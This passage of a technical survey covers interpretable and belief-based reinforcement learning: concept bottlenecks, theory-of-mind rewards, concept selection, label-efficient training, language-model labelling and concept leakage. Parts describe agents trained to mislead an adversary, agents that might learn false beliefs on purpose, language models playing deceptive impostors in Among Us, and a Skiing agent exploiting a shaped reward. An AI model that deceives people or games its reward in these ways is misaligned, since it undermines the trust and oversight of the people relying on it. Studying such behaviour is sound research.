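Here $\rho_t$ is the new policy's probability of the action taken divided by the old policy's, and $A_t$ is the advantage. The clipping removes the incentive to change an action's probability by much in one update. The other two terms are losses to minimise, so PPO needs a minus sign in the sum:

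$$L_{policy}(\sigma) = -\alpha J_{PPO}(\sigma) + \beta L_{belief}(\sigma) + \kappa L_{residual}(\sigma)$$

with positive weights $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\kappa$. The published formula has a plus sign there, which taken literally would train the policy to avoid reward.

Although the sum doesn't show it, only the belief loss updates the network that produces the agent's own beliefs. The policy can therefore learn to use the variable "locked" but, unlike in the tag game, can't change its meaning to suit the task. This restriction also stops the mutual-information penalty from reducing the overlap between the residual and the beliefs by making the beliefs vaguer.

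Oguntola and colleagues give the further reason that an agent might otherwise learn to produce false beliefs on purpose. They reward agents for predicting each other's beliefs, and teammates that always output 0.5 would be very easy to predict. Reward can still affect beliefs indirectly, by changing where the agent goes and therefore what it observes and which examples the belief network learns from.

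### Beliefs about other agents' beliefs

Mirsky, Taylor and Yeoh (2025) point out in *I Know What You Did Last Summer* that most multi-agent reinforcement learning treats the other agents as part of the environment. In psychology, theory of mind is the ability to attribute mental states such as beliefs and goals to others. Oguntola and colleagues build a limited version of it with second-order beliefs.

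Suppose a door is locked, but agent A thinks it is unlocked. Agent B should believe that the door is locked and also that A thinks it is unlocked. B's second-order belief is correct if it matches A's belief, even though A is wrong about the door.

Each agent predicts the belief vector of agent $i$ by adding a learned adjustment to its own beliefs:

$$B_i = b + f(x)_i$$

If $f$ is zero, the agent predicts that everyone shares its beliefs. The agent's reward then includes a term for how well these predictions match the beliefs $b^{(i)}$ that the other agents' networks produced:

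$$r = r_{task} + \lambda\, r_{tom}, \qquad r_{tom} = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} L\big(B_i,\, b^{(i)}\big)$$

where $K$ is the number of agents and $L$ is squared error or cross-entropy. If A gives the door a 0.10 chance of being locked and B predicts 0.10, the cross-entropy is 0.33. If B instead assumes that A shares its own belief of 0.941, the cross-entropy is 2.56. Agents need access to each other's beliefs only in training, so in principle they can later work with people or with agents of another design.

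Oguntola and colleagues use a reward rather than an ordinary training loss because a reward also counts future steps. An agent can earn more reward by moving to where it can watch its teammates, or by communicating with them. It is less clear how the prediction itself improves, since the paper describes no separate loss for it. Policy-gradient methods make successful actions more likely, and the prediction isn't an action, so reward can improve $f$ only by changing what the agent does.

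If $b^{(i)}$ is a probability, as the formula suggests, cross-entropy also gives agents more reward when the others are confident, even if the others are wrong. Even a perfect prediction has a loss, which is 0.33 for a belief of 0.10 and 0.69 for a belief of 0.50.

In *Theory of Mind for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Hanabi*, Fuchs, Chadwick and colleagues (2021) rewarded agents for correcting a partner's beliefs, whereas Oguntola and colleagues reward them for predicting those beliefs. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game, players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other hints. Fuchs and colleagues' agents used a formula to calculate card probabilities, including an estimate of what a partner believed about the partner's own hand, and earned a reward when that estimate moved closer to the true cards.

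Adding the nested beliefs to the input improved on a standard agent only when combined with the reward. In the five-player game, agents with nested beliefs averaged 18.5 points, compared with 15.3 for the standard agent. Agents that estimated only their own cards averaged 18.9, so the second level of belief added nothing there. The second level clearly helped only with four players, where it raised the average from 17.4 to 19.1.

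### A game of deception

Oguntola and colleagues tested their method in a game with two landmarks, one of which is the target. Two green agents share a reward for having one of them close to the target and the red adversary far from it. The adversary wants to reach the target quickly. The episode ends when it touches either landmark or time runs out, with a bonus for the right landmark and a penalty for the wrong one. (The printed formula reverses those two signs.)

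At the start, no agent knows which landmark is the target. The green agents observe one clue about it, the sum of their distances to the target, each multiplied by an unknown coefficient between 0 and 1. A low sum could mean that they are close or that the coefficients are small. The adversary doesn't observe this sum and has to infer the target from how the other agents move. The belief variables therefore cover which landmark is the target and what the coefficients are.

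The researchers trained each configuration from five random starting points, alternating between the green agents and the adversary every 100,000 steps. The table gives the average reward per episode, followed in brackets by what the paper calls the variance.

| Configuration | Green agents | Adversary |
|---|---|---|
| No beliefs | 1.889 (0.23) | −15.32 (0.51) |
| First-order beliefs for all | 2.209 (0.11) | −15.17 (0.29) |
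| First-order for all, second-order reward for green agents | 2.760 (0.44) | −17.78 (0.32) |
| First-order for all, second-order reward for adversary | 1.636 (0.41) | −14.01 (0.30) |

Each side did best when it alone had the second-order reward. Compared with the configuration with first-order beliefs only, the green agents gained 0.55 and the adversary gained 1.16. If the bracketed figures are variances across the five runs, those gains are about 1.7 and 3.4 standard errors. The adversary's gain is therefore fairly convincing. The evidence for the green agents' gain is weaker, although the adversary did clearly worse against them. The green agents' gain of 0.32 from first-order beliefs alone could easily be chance. The paper also reports results from the best hyperparameter setting, and the second-order configurations had an extra hyperparameter to tune, the weight $\lambda$.

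The second-order reward also changed the agents' behaviour. Without beliefs, each green agent drifted to a different landmark while the adversary wandered, and first-order beliefs made little difference. Green agents trained with the second-order reward sometimes swapped landmarks, and an adversary trained with it moved quickly to one landmark. Swapping could be an attempt to mislead the adversary, but it could also help the green agents work out the target, since their clue changes as they move.

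### Reasoning about minds, or extra training signal?

The paper calls these results preliminary, and they come from one simple game. It reports no accuracy for either kind of belief, so it is unclear whether the green agents predicted the adversary's beliefs or whether the adversary was actually misled. The researchers didn't overwrite a belief to see whether the action changed. They also didn't compare their residual with a whitened one or with a policy that had no residual.

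The adversary's improvement has a simpler explanation than theory of mind. Once the green agents have worked out the target, their beliefs about it are close to the truth, so rewarding the adversary for matching those beliefs is much the same as rewarding it for identifying the target. The adversary could do this with $f$ fixed at zero, which would leave it with no separate representation of anyone else's beliefs. Two useful controls would be to train an agent with $f$ fixed at zero and to test predictions in episodes where another agent is wrong. Beliefs about the world and beliefs about another agent's beliefs require different answers only in those episodes.

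Later work makes it more plausible that prediction labels help simply by improving the policy's memory. Huang, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Auxiliary Learning for Belief-based Multi-Agent Systems*, trained agents to predict their teammates' movements and future rewards from a memory that the policy also used. They discarded the predictor after training, and the policy never received its outputs. Even without an explicit belief variable, the agents performed an average of 16% better in a predator-prey game and simulated football.

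Agents may also learn to predict only the partners they trained with. In a master's thesis, Ruhdorfer found that theory-of-mind prediction tasks made agents better at playing with copies of themselves but tended to make them worse with other partners. Training with a diverse population of partners helped. Oguntola and colleagues did not test their agents with unfamiliar partners.

*Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems* (Mirakhor, 2026), a thesis from the same laboratory as the deception game, shows why scores are poor evidence of deception. Mirakhor had 21 language models play more than 8,700 games of Among Us, in which hidden impostors try to avoid being voted out, and asked the models for their beliefs at fixed points in the discussion. Ratings based on wins correlated strongly with how well models detected impostors (0.81) but only weakly with how well they deceived others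 (0.22). Impostors' ratings tracked survival better than deception. Similarly, a higher reward for the green agents in the landmark game doesn't establish that they changed what the adversary believed.

Even with better measurements, researchers might disagree about what to call the result. Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026) note in *ToM4AI 2026* that scientists and engineers still lack a shared account of what theory of mind is.

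### Calculating another agent's beliefs

Some recent methods calculate second-order beliefs instead of learning them from other agents' belief variables. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (Sane, Sivachandran and Paleja, 2026) studies games where each player has a hidden role. The agent uses Bayes' rule to estimate how each of its actions changes an observer's belief about its role. If spies take an action 80% of the time and other players take it 20% of the time, an observer who gave the agent a 50% chance of being a spy should raise that to 80% after seeing it take the action.

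An earlier method, Bayesian Belief Manipulation, always rewards the agent for hiding its role. It divides the action's probability under the true role by its average probability under the observer's current belief, here $0.8/0.5 = 1.6$, and gives a reward of $-\log 1.6 = -0.47$. Sane and colleagues instead train a value function that takes the observers' estimated beliefs as input, and adjust the policy towards actions that should lead to more valuable beliefs several steps later. Depending on the task reward, the agent may hide its role from enemies or reveal it to allies. Their method achieved higher rewards than both Bayesian Belief Manipulation and ordinary PPO, especially in games that mix cooperation and competition. The belief estimates assume that observers apply Bayes' rule and correctly predict how each role behaves. This assumption is easier to meet in these experiments because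 all agents share one policy network. *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference* (2025) likewise gives an agent separate beliefs for itself and its partner, and updates both while planning ahead.

Other methods train beliefs without the true values that the belief loss requires. *When to Communicate* (2026) adds eight "belief" outputs to each agent and trains them only through the policy's own loss. The outputs sum to one, as probabilities do, but none of them stands for a particular fact, so nobody can check whether such a belief is true. *EpiAgent* (2026) also trains without labels, but its beliefs are about specific facts. Its language-model agents guess what private information other players hold, and training favours guesses that predict what those players do next. This method can't distinguish between guesses that predict the same behaviour, such as two different hands of cards that would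 lead a player to make the same moves.

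## Which concepts should be used, and who labels them?

The concept policies described so far used a list of concepts that researchers wrote by hand and code that supplied the true value of every concept during training. The choice of concepts matters a great deal, since the hard policies in the tag game barely beat the baseline without position and orientation. Such code is usually unavailable outside a simulator, so a person or another model has to look at situations and label them.

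### Concepts as groups of states

Raman and colleagues choose concepts automatically from a larger bank of candidates. They treat a set of yes-or-no concepts as a state abstraction, a rule that puts two states in the same group if every chosen concept has the same value in both. A hard policy must treat all states in a group the same way, so a good set of concepts groups only states that should be treated similarly.

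The Q-distance between two states is the largest difference between their Q-values for any one action:

$$D_{s,s'} = \max_a \left|Q^\pi(s,a) - Q^\pi(s',a)\right|$$

Here $\pi$ is a good policy already trained without concepts. In the corridor, for example, the lock changes only the value of trying the door from cell 2, so the Q-distance between the locked and unlocked states is $0.9 - 0.656 = 0.244$.

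The abstraction error of a set of concepts is the largest Q-distance within any of its groups:

$$\epsilon(g) = \max_{s,s':\, g(s)=g(s')} D_{s,s'}$$

Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, proved a limit on how much value an agent can lose by acting on groups instead of states. If the Q-values come from the optimal policy, then in every state

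$$V^*(s) - V_g(s) \le \frac{2\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $V_g$ is the value of the policy that is optimal for the grouped version of the task. Planning with groups misjudges each Q-value by at most $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. Comparing two misjudged actions can cost twice that, and the agent may make such a mistake at every step, which adds the second factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$.

### A loop of four states

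Raman and colleagues illustrate the choice of concepts with four states in a ring, numbered 1 to 4. At each step the agent moves left, stays or moves right. It earns 1 for each step it starts in state 1 or 3, and nothing in state 2 or 4.

With $\gamma = 0.9$, staying in state 1 or 3 forever is worth $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 10$. From state 2 or 4 the best move is to either neighbour, which is worth $0.9 \times 10 = 9$. The average over the four states is 9.5. The optimal Q-values are:

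| State | Left | Stay | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1 | 10 | 9.1 |
| 2 | 9 | 8.1 | 9 |
| 3 | 9.1 | 10 | 9.1 |
| 4 | 9 | 8.1 | 9 |

Suppose the policy may use only one concept, "the number is even", which groups state 1 with 3 and state 2 with 4. The agent can stay in odd states and move right from even ones, which is optimal, so the average value is still 9.5. The rows within each group are identical, so the abstraction error is 0.

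"The number is divisible by three" separates state 3 from the rest. The agent can stay in state 3, for a value of 10, but has to do the same thing in states 1, 2 and 4. Staying would strand it in states 2 and 4, so it does better to move right:

$$V(2) = 0.9 \times 10 = 9, \qquad V(1) = 1 + 0.9 \times 9 = 9.1, \qquad V(4) = 0.9 \times 9.1 = 8.19$$

The average is $(9.1 + 9 + 10 + 8.19)/4 \approx 9.07$. Moving left gives the same average.

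This concept groups states 1 and 2 together, although staying is worth 10 in the first and 8.1 in the second. Its abstraction error is therefore 1.9, and the bound on lost value is $2 \times 1.9 / 0.1^2 = 380$. The true loss is 0.9 in state 1, 0.81 in state 4 and zero elsewhere. No policy in this task can earn more than 10, so the bound is uninformative. As Abel and colleagues point out, this is the case whenever the bound exceeds the highest possible value, which is $1/(1-\gamma)$ when rewards lie between 0 and 1. The bound exceeds that value when the abstraction error is above 0.05 for $\gamma = 0.9$, or above 0.005 for $\gamma = 0.99$.

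The bound is still useful when the abstraction error is at or near zero. If the error is zero, the bound guarantees that the concepts lose nothing, and researchers can check this without training a policy on them. It also guarantees that the loss approaches zero as the error does.

The abstraction error can't rank two sets of concepts whose errors are both large. A third concept, "the number is 1 or 2", groups state 1 with 2 and state 3 with 4, and its abstraction error is also 1.9. But if the agent stays in state 3 to collect rewards, it must also stay in state 4, where it earns nothing. With one fixed action per group, the best average is 7.03, compared with 9.07 for "divisible by three". The abstraction error compares the Q-values of grouped states, but it doesn't measure whether one action would suit them all reasonably well.

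### Decision-Relevant Selection

Raman and colleagues prove that finding the best set of concepts is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. Even small tasks have too many possible sets to try them all. Their version of MiniGrid has 44 candidate concepts, and there are about 7.7 billion ways to choose 11 of them.

Their algorithm, Decision-Relevant Selection (DRS), turns the choice into an integer programme, an optimisation problem whose variables are whole numbers. The variable $x_j$ is 1 if the algorithm keeps concept $j$, and $Y_{s,s'}$ is 1 if the chosen concepts separate states $s$ and $s'$. A standard solver then minimises the total Q-distance between states left in the same group:

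$$\min_{x,Y} \sum_{s,s'} D_{s,s'}\,(1 - Y_{s,s'})$$

subject to three main constraints:

$$\sum_j x_j \le k, \qquad Y_{s,s'} \le \sum_j x_j\, \mathbf{1}[c_j(s) \ne c_j(s')], \qquad \sum_{\pi(s)\ne\pi(s')} Y_{s,s'} \ge \rho \sum_{\pi(s)\ne\pi(s')} 1$$

The first allows at most $k$ concepts. The second counts a pair of states as separated only if at least one chosen concept differs between them. The third requires the chosen concepts to separate at least a share $\rho$ of the pairs in which the original policy takes different actions.

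In the ring, with $k=1$, DRS selects "even", whose groups have a total distance of zero. The other two concepts tie at 3.8.

Raman and colleagues prove that one version of the programme finds the smallest possible abstraction error. That version sets $\rho = 0$ and adds a rule that a pair may count as separated only if every pair with a larger Q-distance does too. In the experiments, they set $\rho = 0.75$ and dropped the rule, which had lowered scores in CartPole. Without the rule, the programme minimises a total instead of a maximum, so the proof doesn't cover the version they tested.

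DRS also needs a competent policy before it can choose concepts for an interpretable one. The researchers ran such a policy for 200,000 steps to collect states and Q-values, then merged states that had the same value for every candidate concept. Merging keeps the problem manageable because few combinations of values occur in practice. In Pong, 228 yes-or-no concepts allow $2^{228}$ combinations, but only 1,951 occurred. Selection took under ten minutes in every environment. In MiniGrid, selection worked well even when the first policy had trained for only 100,000 steps.

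A second version, DRS-log, allows for mistakes in the concept layer. If a concept differs between two states and the network predicts it correctly 95% of the time, its two predictions differ with probability $0.95^2 + 0.05^2 = 0.905$, assuming independent errors. DRS-log accounts for these probabilities when choosing concepts.

### What the selected concepts achieved

The researchers tested both algorithms in CartPole (balancing a pole on a moving cart), MiniGrid, the Atari games Pong and Boxing, and a simulator of insulin dosing for diabetes. They kept a quarter of the candidate concepts and trained with six random seeds. For comparison, they chose concepts at random, chose those that varied most across states, and used a greedy method that favours concepts with similar Q-values on each side of the split.

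When the policy received the true concept values, DRS beat the best of these alternatives by 159% in CartPole, 44% in insulin dosing, 28% in MiniGrid and 5% in Boxing, but did poorly in Pong. The researchers also tested learned concept values in every environment except insulin dosing. With these values, DRS and DRS-log were at least 58% better in CartPole and at or near the top in the other environments, including Pong. Raman and colleagues suggest that the concepts DRS chose for Pong work better under uncertainty, but they don't test this.

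The percentages depend on each scale's zero point. In insulin dosing, the researchers chose a reward of −20 as zero, based on how their policies had performed. A different zero would have changed the 44% but not the ranking.

DRS's choices in MiniGrid make sense. On average, it kept three of the four concepts for the direction the agent faces, which is enough to work out the fourth. The variance and greedy methods left direction out. DRS kept only one of the ten concepts for the key's position and one of the ten for the door's.

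In bird classification, DRS and the variance method both recovered the 112 attributes that researchers usually select by hand from a list of 312, so this result doesn't favour decision-relevance over variance.

Policies with DRS concepts also scored higher than the alternatives when half their concepts were corrected at run time, by 87% in MiniGrid but only 0.5% in Boxing. The accompanying theorem assumes that a concept set with a lower abstraction error never has a lower value, and therefore that two sets with equal errors have equal values. The ring is a counterexample, since two of its concepts have the same error but very different values.

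### Labelling a few hundred states

DRS chooses among concepts whose values someone can already supply. Zabounidis and colleagues' method needs those values at every training step, or 1 to 15 million labelled states in the tasks below. *LICORICE* (Ye, Milani and colleagues, 2024) reduced this to between 300 and 5,000. Each label covers all the concepts in one state, so 300 labels in DoorKey, which has 12 concepts, still require 3,600 values.

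LICORICE alternates between learning concepts and learning to act. It divides the label budget equally among several rounds, each with four steps:

1. The current policy plays, and the algorithm keeps a random 2% or 10% of the states it visits. Consecutive states are nearly identical, so labelling them all would waste the budget. It collects four to ten times as many candidates as it can afford to label.
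2. Five separate networks learn the concepts from the labels gathered so far, and the algorithm requests labels for the candidates on which they disagree most.
3. The concept layer trains on all the labels.
4. The concept layer stays fixed while the rest of the policy learns from reward.

For a discrete concept, disagreement is the share of networks that don't vote for the most popular answer:

$$\alpha(s) = 1 - \max_c \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\tilde g_i(s) = c]$$

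If three of the five networks classify a door as open and two as closed, $\alpha = 0.4$. If all five agree, $\alpha = 0$.

The rounds matter because a policy visits different states as it improves. An untrained agent in DoorKey rarely gets through the door, so labels collected only at the start would include few states beyond it. Fixing the concept layer in the last step stops reward from changing what the concepts mean. For discrete concepts, the layer passes on only the most likely value, so the rest of the policy can't distinguish a belief of 0.55 from one of 0.95.

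The table shows rewards as a share of the reward an agent gets when given the true concept values. "Best alternative" is the best of three simpler ways to use the same number of labels: labeling the first states visited, labeling random states, or labeling the states with the most disagreement but doing so all at the start. In the last two columns, the labels came from GPT-4o, a vision-language model (one that takes both images and text).

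| Task | Labels | LICORICE | Best alternative | LICORICE with GPT-4o labels | GPT-4o labelling error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole from images | 500 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.24 (squared error) |
| DoorKey | 300 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 30% |
| DynamicObstacles | 300 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 13% |
| Boxing | 3,000 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.22 | 82% |
| Pong | 5,000 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.13 | 87% |

With accurate labels, LICORICE matched policies that had received millions of them. Its advantage over simpler methods was large only in CartPole, and was moderate in DoorKey. Different parts of the method mattered in different tasks. The CartPole score fell to 0.53 with a single round, the DoorKey score fell to 0.78 without the random thinning of states, and the DynamicObstacles score fell to 0.58 without the selection by disagreement, though the last score varied enormously between runs.

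The accurate labels in these experiments came from the tasks' source code or the games' memory, which stood in for a careful human annotator. Real annotators make mistakes, and nobody could reliably judge a paddle's acceleration, one of the Pong concepts, from a few frames.

High reward also doesn't mean that the concepts are right. With 1,000 labels, LICORICE reached 99% of the maximum reward in Pong while 65% of its concept values were wrong. Each concept in Pong has between 88 and 704 possible values and only an exact match counts as correct, so many of the errors may be near misses.

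### When a model supplies the labels

GPT-4o did best on small grids, where the prompt could explain exactly what to look for, but it was unreliable even there. In DoorKey, it was wrong about whether the door was open 38% of the time, while random guessing would be wrong half the time.

In CartPole, GPT-4o did worst on speeds, which require comparing several frames. Its mean squared error of 0.01 for the pole's angle corresponds to a typical error of about 0.1, which is large for an angle that only ranges from −0.21 to 0.21. More labels didn't reliably help, since they can average out random mistakes but reinforce systematic ones. In Boxing, the score fell from 0.34 with 1,000 GPT-4o labels to 0.22 with 3,000.

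Models newer than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, can be much better at finding objects in game frames. Baghel and Chopra (2026), in *See, Symbolize, Act*, asked three models to list the objects and their coordinates in frames from Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders. Claude-4-Sonnet had an F1 score of 0.715, Gemini-2.5-Pro 0.189 and GPT-4o 0.124. F1 penalises both missed and invented objects, and its maximum is 1.

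Enlarging the frames from 160 by 210 pixels to 1280 by 720 also roughly doubled Claude's score, from 0.31 to 0.68. Ye and colleagues described the Boxing screen to GPT-4o as 160 by 210 pixels and the Pong screen as 84 by 84. Small images may therefore explain part of GPT-4o's failure.

Baghel and Chopra also had the models play the games, with and without their own lists of objects. In Space Invaders, the list raised Claude's score from 80 to 150 but lowered GPT-4o's from 130 to 65. They ran only two seeds per condition, but the pattern fits the models' accuracy and suggests that a wrong list can be worse than none.

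How well a model labels also depends on the images. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) compares automatic labels with reference labels in three image collections, using precision (the share of a model's "yes" answers that are right) and recall (the share of true cases it finds). The best model scored above 90% on both for bird photographs. The best scores were about 67% for celebrity faces and barely 30% for pictures of 3D shapes, even though those scenes look simple to a person.

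*ConceptTree* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) automates both the choice of concepts and the labelling for real robots. A language model proposes concepts for a task, and GPT-5.1 labels each one yes or no in every training image. A concept layer learns to reproduce these labels, so the robot doesn't need GPT-5.1 when it acts. A decision tree then picks the robot's next skill by checking a few concept values in turn. Across four tasks, including heating bread and brewing coffee, this method had the best overall completion rates of the methods tested.

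The system learns from an expert's choices instead of reward. It also trains the concept layer to help predict those choices, so the layer's values can come to differ from GPT-5.1's answers, just as they can come to differ from the true labels in joint training.

Because automatic labels will contain errors, *CDE* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains the agent to reconstruct them as a side task rather than act on them directly. The agent earns extra reward based on how accurately it reconstructs the labels, which steers its exploration towards relevant objects. The method tolerated noisy labels, and the resulting policy succeeded in 80% of attempts at a task with a real robot arm. As with Koh and colleagues' side task, overwriting a reconstructed concept wouldn't change the action.

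### Letting reward correct the concepts

A language model can also define a concept instead of labelling examples. *GRAIL* (Shindo, Rößler and colleagues, 2026) starts with such definitions and adjusts them using reward. The paper tests this method in three Atari games. In Kangaroo, the player climbs ladders to reach a child at the top. In Seaquest, a submarine rescues divers before its oxygen runs out, and in Skiing, the player steers downhill between flags.

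Part of each policy consists of logical rules. In Kangaroo, for example, one rule is to move right if the player is left of a ladder and on the same level. The phrase "left of" needs a different definition in each game. In Kangaroo it should apply only to a ladder on the player's platform, while in Seaquest the difference in height doesn't matter.

For each relation, a language model writes a short program. The program that Shindo and colleagues print for "left of ladder" returns 1 if the player is to the left and at most eight units higher or lower, and 0 otherwise. A small neural network then learns its own version, $v$, which takes the horizontal and vertical distance between two objects and returns a number between 0 and 1. The training loss is

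$$L = L_{RL} + c\left(1 - \eta\,\frac{t}{T}\right) L_{align}$$

where $L_{RL}$ is the reinforcement-learning loss and $L_{align}$ is the cross-entropy between $v$ and the program's answers, averaged over a 49-by-49 grid of distances. The weight $c$ sets how strongly the program guides the network. If $\eta = 1$, this guidance fades to zero by the last training step, $T$.

Training begins in simplified games without enemies, where only the rules control the player. The table gives average scores over three seeds. Higher scores are better, which in Skiing means closer to zero.

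| Source of the definitions | Kangaroo | Seaquest | Skiing |
|---|---|---|---|
| human expert | 3683 | 983 | – |
| Claude's program, unchanged | 910 | 559 | −5388 |
| GPT-4o's program, unchanged | 1112 | 783 | −5171 |
| reward alone | 1280 | 953 | −5086 |
| GRAIL with Claude | 3625 | 981 | −5021 |
| GRAIL with GPT-4o | 3540 | 874 | −5253 |

In Kangaroo, neither the programs nor reward was enough on its own, but together they nearly matched the expert's definitions. In the other two games, the programs added little. Reward alone did almost as well as GRAIL with Claude and better than GRAIL with GPT-4o.

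The researchers then froze the definitions, restored the enemies and trained a neural network to share control with the rules. In Kangaroo, GRAIL with Claude scored highest, with 8155 points against 5925 for the expert's definitions, but it reached the child only 0.79 times per episode against 3.48. In Seaquest, the expert version scored 4706 but never rescued all six divers. GRAIL with GPT-4o scored only 334 but rescued all six about once per episode. Whether the learned concepts were better therefore depends on whether the aim is points or rescues.

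Some of the learned definitions are sensible adaptations. In Skiing with Claude's program, "left of the flag" came to mean "to the left of the flag and some way uphill", because the player has to steer before reaching the flag. Others are wrong. In some Kangaroo runs, "left of ladder" and "right of ladder" were also true near unrelated ladders on other platforms. "On ladder" tended to be true near the top platform even when the ladder was lower down, probably because reaching the top earns so much reward.

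These errors usually appeared when the weight $c$ was too low. But keeping the network close to the program doesn't fully solve the problem, because in Kangaroo the agent reached more goals as its definitions moved away from the program's. Shindo and colleagues found the errors by inspecting maps of where each relation was true, and some of the agents with these errors had reasonable scores.

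## Does a concept layer explain the policy's actions?

A policy with a concept layer and no residual computes its action only from named values. As with the wheeled robots in the tag game, an engineer can trace a mistake to a wrong concept value or to the action head, and overwrite a wrong value to see what the agent does instead. *Concept-Based Understanding of Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* reports that such interventions can be used to reliably detect whether a team of agents has learned to coordinate.

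But the action head is usually a neural network, so we can know its inputs without knowing how it combines them. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues replaced the action head with readable rules. Their paper offers the best evidence that a concept layer can explain what an agent does.

### From objects to a decision tree

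Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents (SCoBots) play Atari games in three stages. An object extractor turns each frame into a list of objects with properties such as type, position, previous position, size and colour. A relation extractor applies fixed functions to those objects to compute, for example, the vertical distance between two of them or the speed of one. An action selector then uses these relations to choose a move. The relation functions are ordinary code, so training can't change what "distance" means.

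The action selector starts as a small neural network that learns from reward. An algorithm called VIPER then copies it into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests on the concept values. VIPER trains the tree on the network's actions in the states that the tree reaches, and gives more weight to states where a wrong action would lose more reward. In one Skiing state, the tree steered right because the signed horizontal distance to the left flag was greater than 15 pixels.

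Delfosse and colleagues trained each agent three times, for 20 million frames. The deep agents in the table are standard networks that learn from pixels. "Guided" means that the researchers removed concepts they considered unimportant and, in some games, added rewards.

| Game | Deep agent | SCoBots | SCoBots, guided | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 2127 | 5080 | 5043 | 8503 |
| Bowling | 102 | 107 | 137 | 161 |
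| Boxing | 90 | 97 | 69 | 4 |
| Freeway | 33.6 | 32.8 | 32.9 | 29.6 |
| Kangaroo | 790 | 2777 | 4050 | 3035 |
| Pong | 16.4 | 17.2 | 17.5 | 14.6 |
| Seaquest | 837 | 1055 | 2411 | 20182 |
| Skiing | −23004 | −23004 | −6530 | −4336 |
| Tennis | −0.9 | 2.4 | 0.0 | −8.3 |

The unguided agents are the fairer comparison because they had no extra rewards. They scored higher than the deep agents in seven games, most clearly in Asterix and Kangaroo. However, SCoBots received nearly perfect object lists from the game's memory, while the deep agents had to find the objects themselves. The deep agents also scored unusually low under these settings, in which the game randomly repeats a quarter of actions. They scored 13,297 in Kangaroo under older settings.

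The advantage doesn't depend entirely on perfect object lists. When the researchers hid 5% of objects and added position errors of about three pixels, versions with a neural action selector learned about as well in every game except Kangaroo. Removing the relations hurt the neural versions in only one game but hurt the decision trees in six. A tree that tests one number at a time can't easily recompute a distance from two positions, as a neural network can.

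### A shortcut in Pong

In Pong, each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. The researchers inspected the unguided agent's tree and found that it chose moves based on the vertical distance between the two paddles, largely ignoring the ball. They then found that the game moves the opponent's paddle to follow the ball with a small delay, so the heights of the ball and that paddle had a correlation of 0.996. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make the opponent's paddle the more reliable guide. Like the red door in the corridor, the opponent's paddle coincided with the relevant feature throughout training.

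To test this explanation, the researchers made the opponent invisible while it continued to play. Both the SCoBots and the deep agents fell to the level of random play. The deep agents' result was surprising because maps of which pixels mattered to them had highlighted the ball as well as both paddles. Since an invisible opponent is unfamiliar and could have confused the agents for other reasons, the researchers also made a version in which the opponent stays visible but stops moving after it returns the ball. They cite results from both versions as evidence against trusting the maps.

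Removing the opponent from the list of objects corrected the strategy. Guided agents trained without it scored 17.5 in ordinary Pong, about the same as before, and could also play when the opponent was invisible. The tree had provided evidence of the problem, and tests in the modified games then confirmed that it also affected agents with no concept layer.

The paper's other corrections changed the reward rather than the concepts. In Skiing, the agent learned to stop between the flags when it was rewarded for staying close to them, so the researchers had to add a reward for speed. The named concepts made these rewards easy to write, but the improved scores don't show that the concepts explain the agent's choices.

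### When a score carries more than its name

A learned concept layer outputs scores, and a score can contain more information than a yes or no. Suppose an agent stands at a fork in front of a locked door, and the key is equally likely to be on the left or the right. Its only concept is "locked", and a person reads any score above 0.5 as "yes". The network outputs 0.6 when the key is on the left and 0.9 when it is on the right. The action head chooses left if the score is below 0.75 and right if it is above.

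The agent always finds the key, and the concept is always correct. But "it went right because the door was locked" is a false explanation, since the door was also locked when it went left. The action depends on the key's position, which the variable named "locked" also encodes.

*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines the amount of leakage as the information that the scores $\hat c$ give about the answer $y$ beyond what the yes-or-no concepts $c$ give:

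$$I(y;\hat c \mid c) = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat c, c)$$

Here $H$ is uncertainty in bits. At the fork, knowing that the door is locked leaves one bit of uncertainty about the correct direction, and the score removes all of it, so the leakage is one bit.

Correcting the concept can now do harm. If a person replaces 0.6 with 1 because the door is locked, the agent turns right, away from the key. The joint model of Koh and colleagues that got worse when corrected may have had a similar problem.

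Giving the concept loss more weight doesn't necessarily help. The average cross-entropy for scores of 0.6 and 0.9 is 0.31. If the network uses 0.98 and 0.99 instead, the average drops to 0.015, and the action head can still distinguish the two scores. Even with twenty times the weight, the weighted loss is no higher than before.

Different actions at 0.6 and 0.9 aren't always a sign of leakage, though. In the corridor with the flashing sign, the agent should try the door when its belief that the door is locked is 0.6 and fetch the key when that belief is 0.9. Those scores are true probabilities, so the door is locked in 60% of the situations with a score of 0.6, whereas at the fork it is locked every time.

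Rounding every score to 0 or 1 would remove the leak at the fork, and the agent would then find the key only half the time. Rounding would also discard a useful belief in the corridor, where an agent whose belief of 0.6 was rounded to 1 would fetch the key, worth 0.729, even though trying the door is worth 0.754.

Leakage also occurs when nobody trains the concepts to help with the task. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021), concept scores carried useful information about the answer even though the concepts were irrelevant to it. A score depends on how clear-cut a case is, so two images that both count as "yes" can get different scores. Training the concept layer first therefore didn't fully prevent leakage, and neither did whitening or adding unnamed variables. This matters for policies whose designers freeze the concept layer before training the rest. LICORICE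 avoids leakage through graded scores, at least for discrete concepts, because it passes on only the most likely value.

*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports the same effect on artificial data designed so that the concepts gave no information about the answer. Accuracy was high with the concept scores and fell to about 0.5 when these were rounded.

### How to detect leakage

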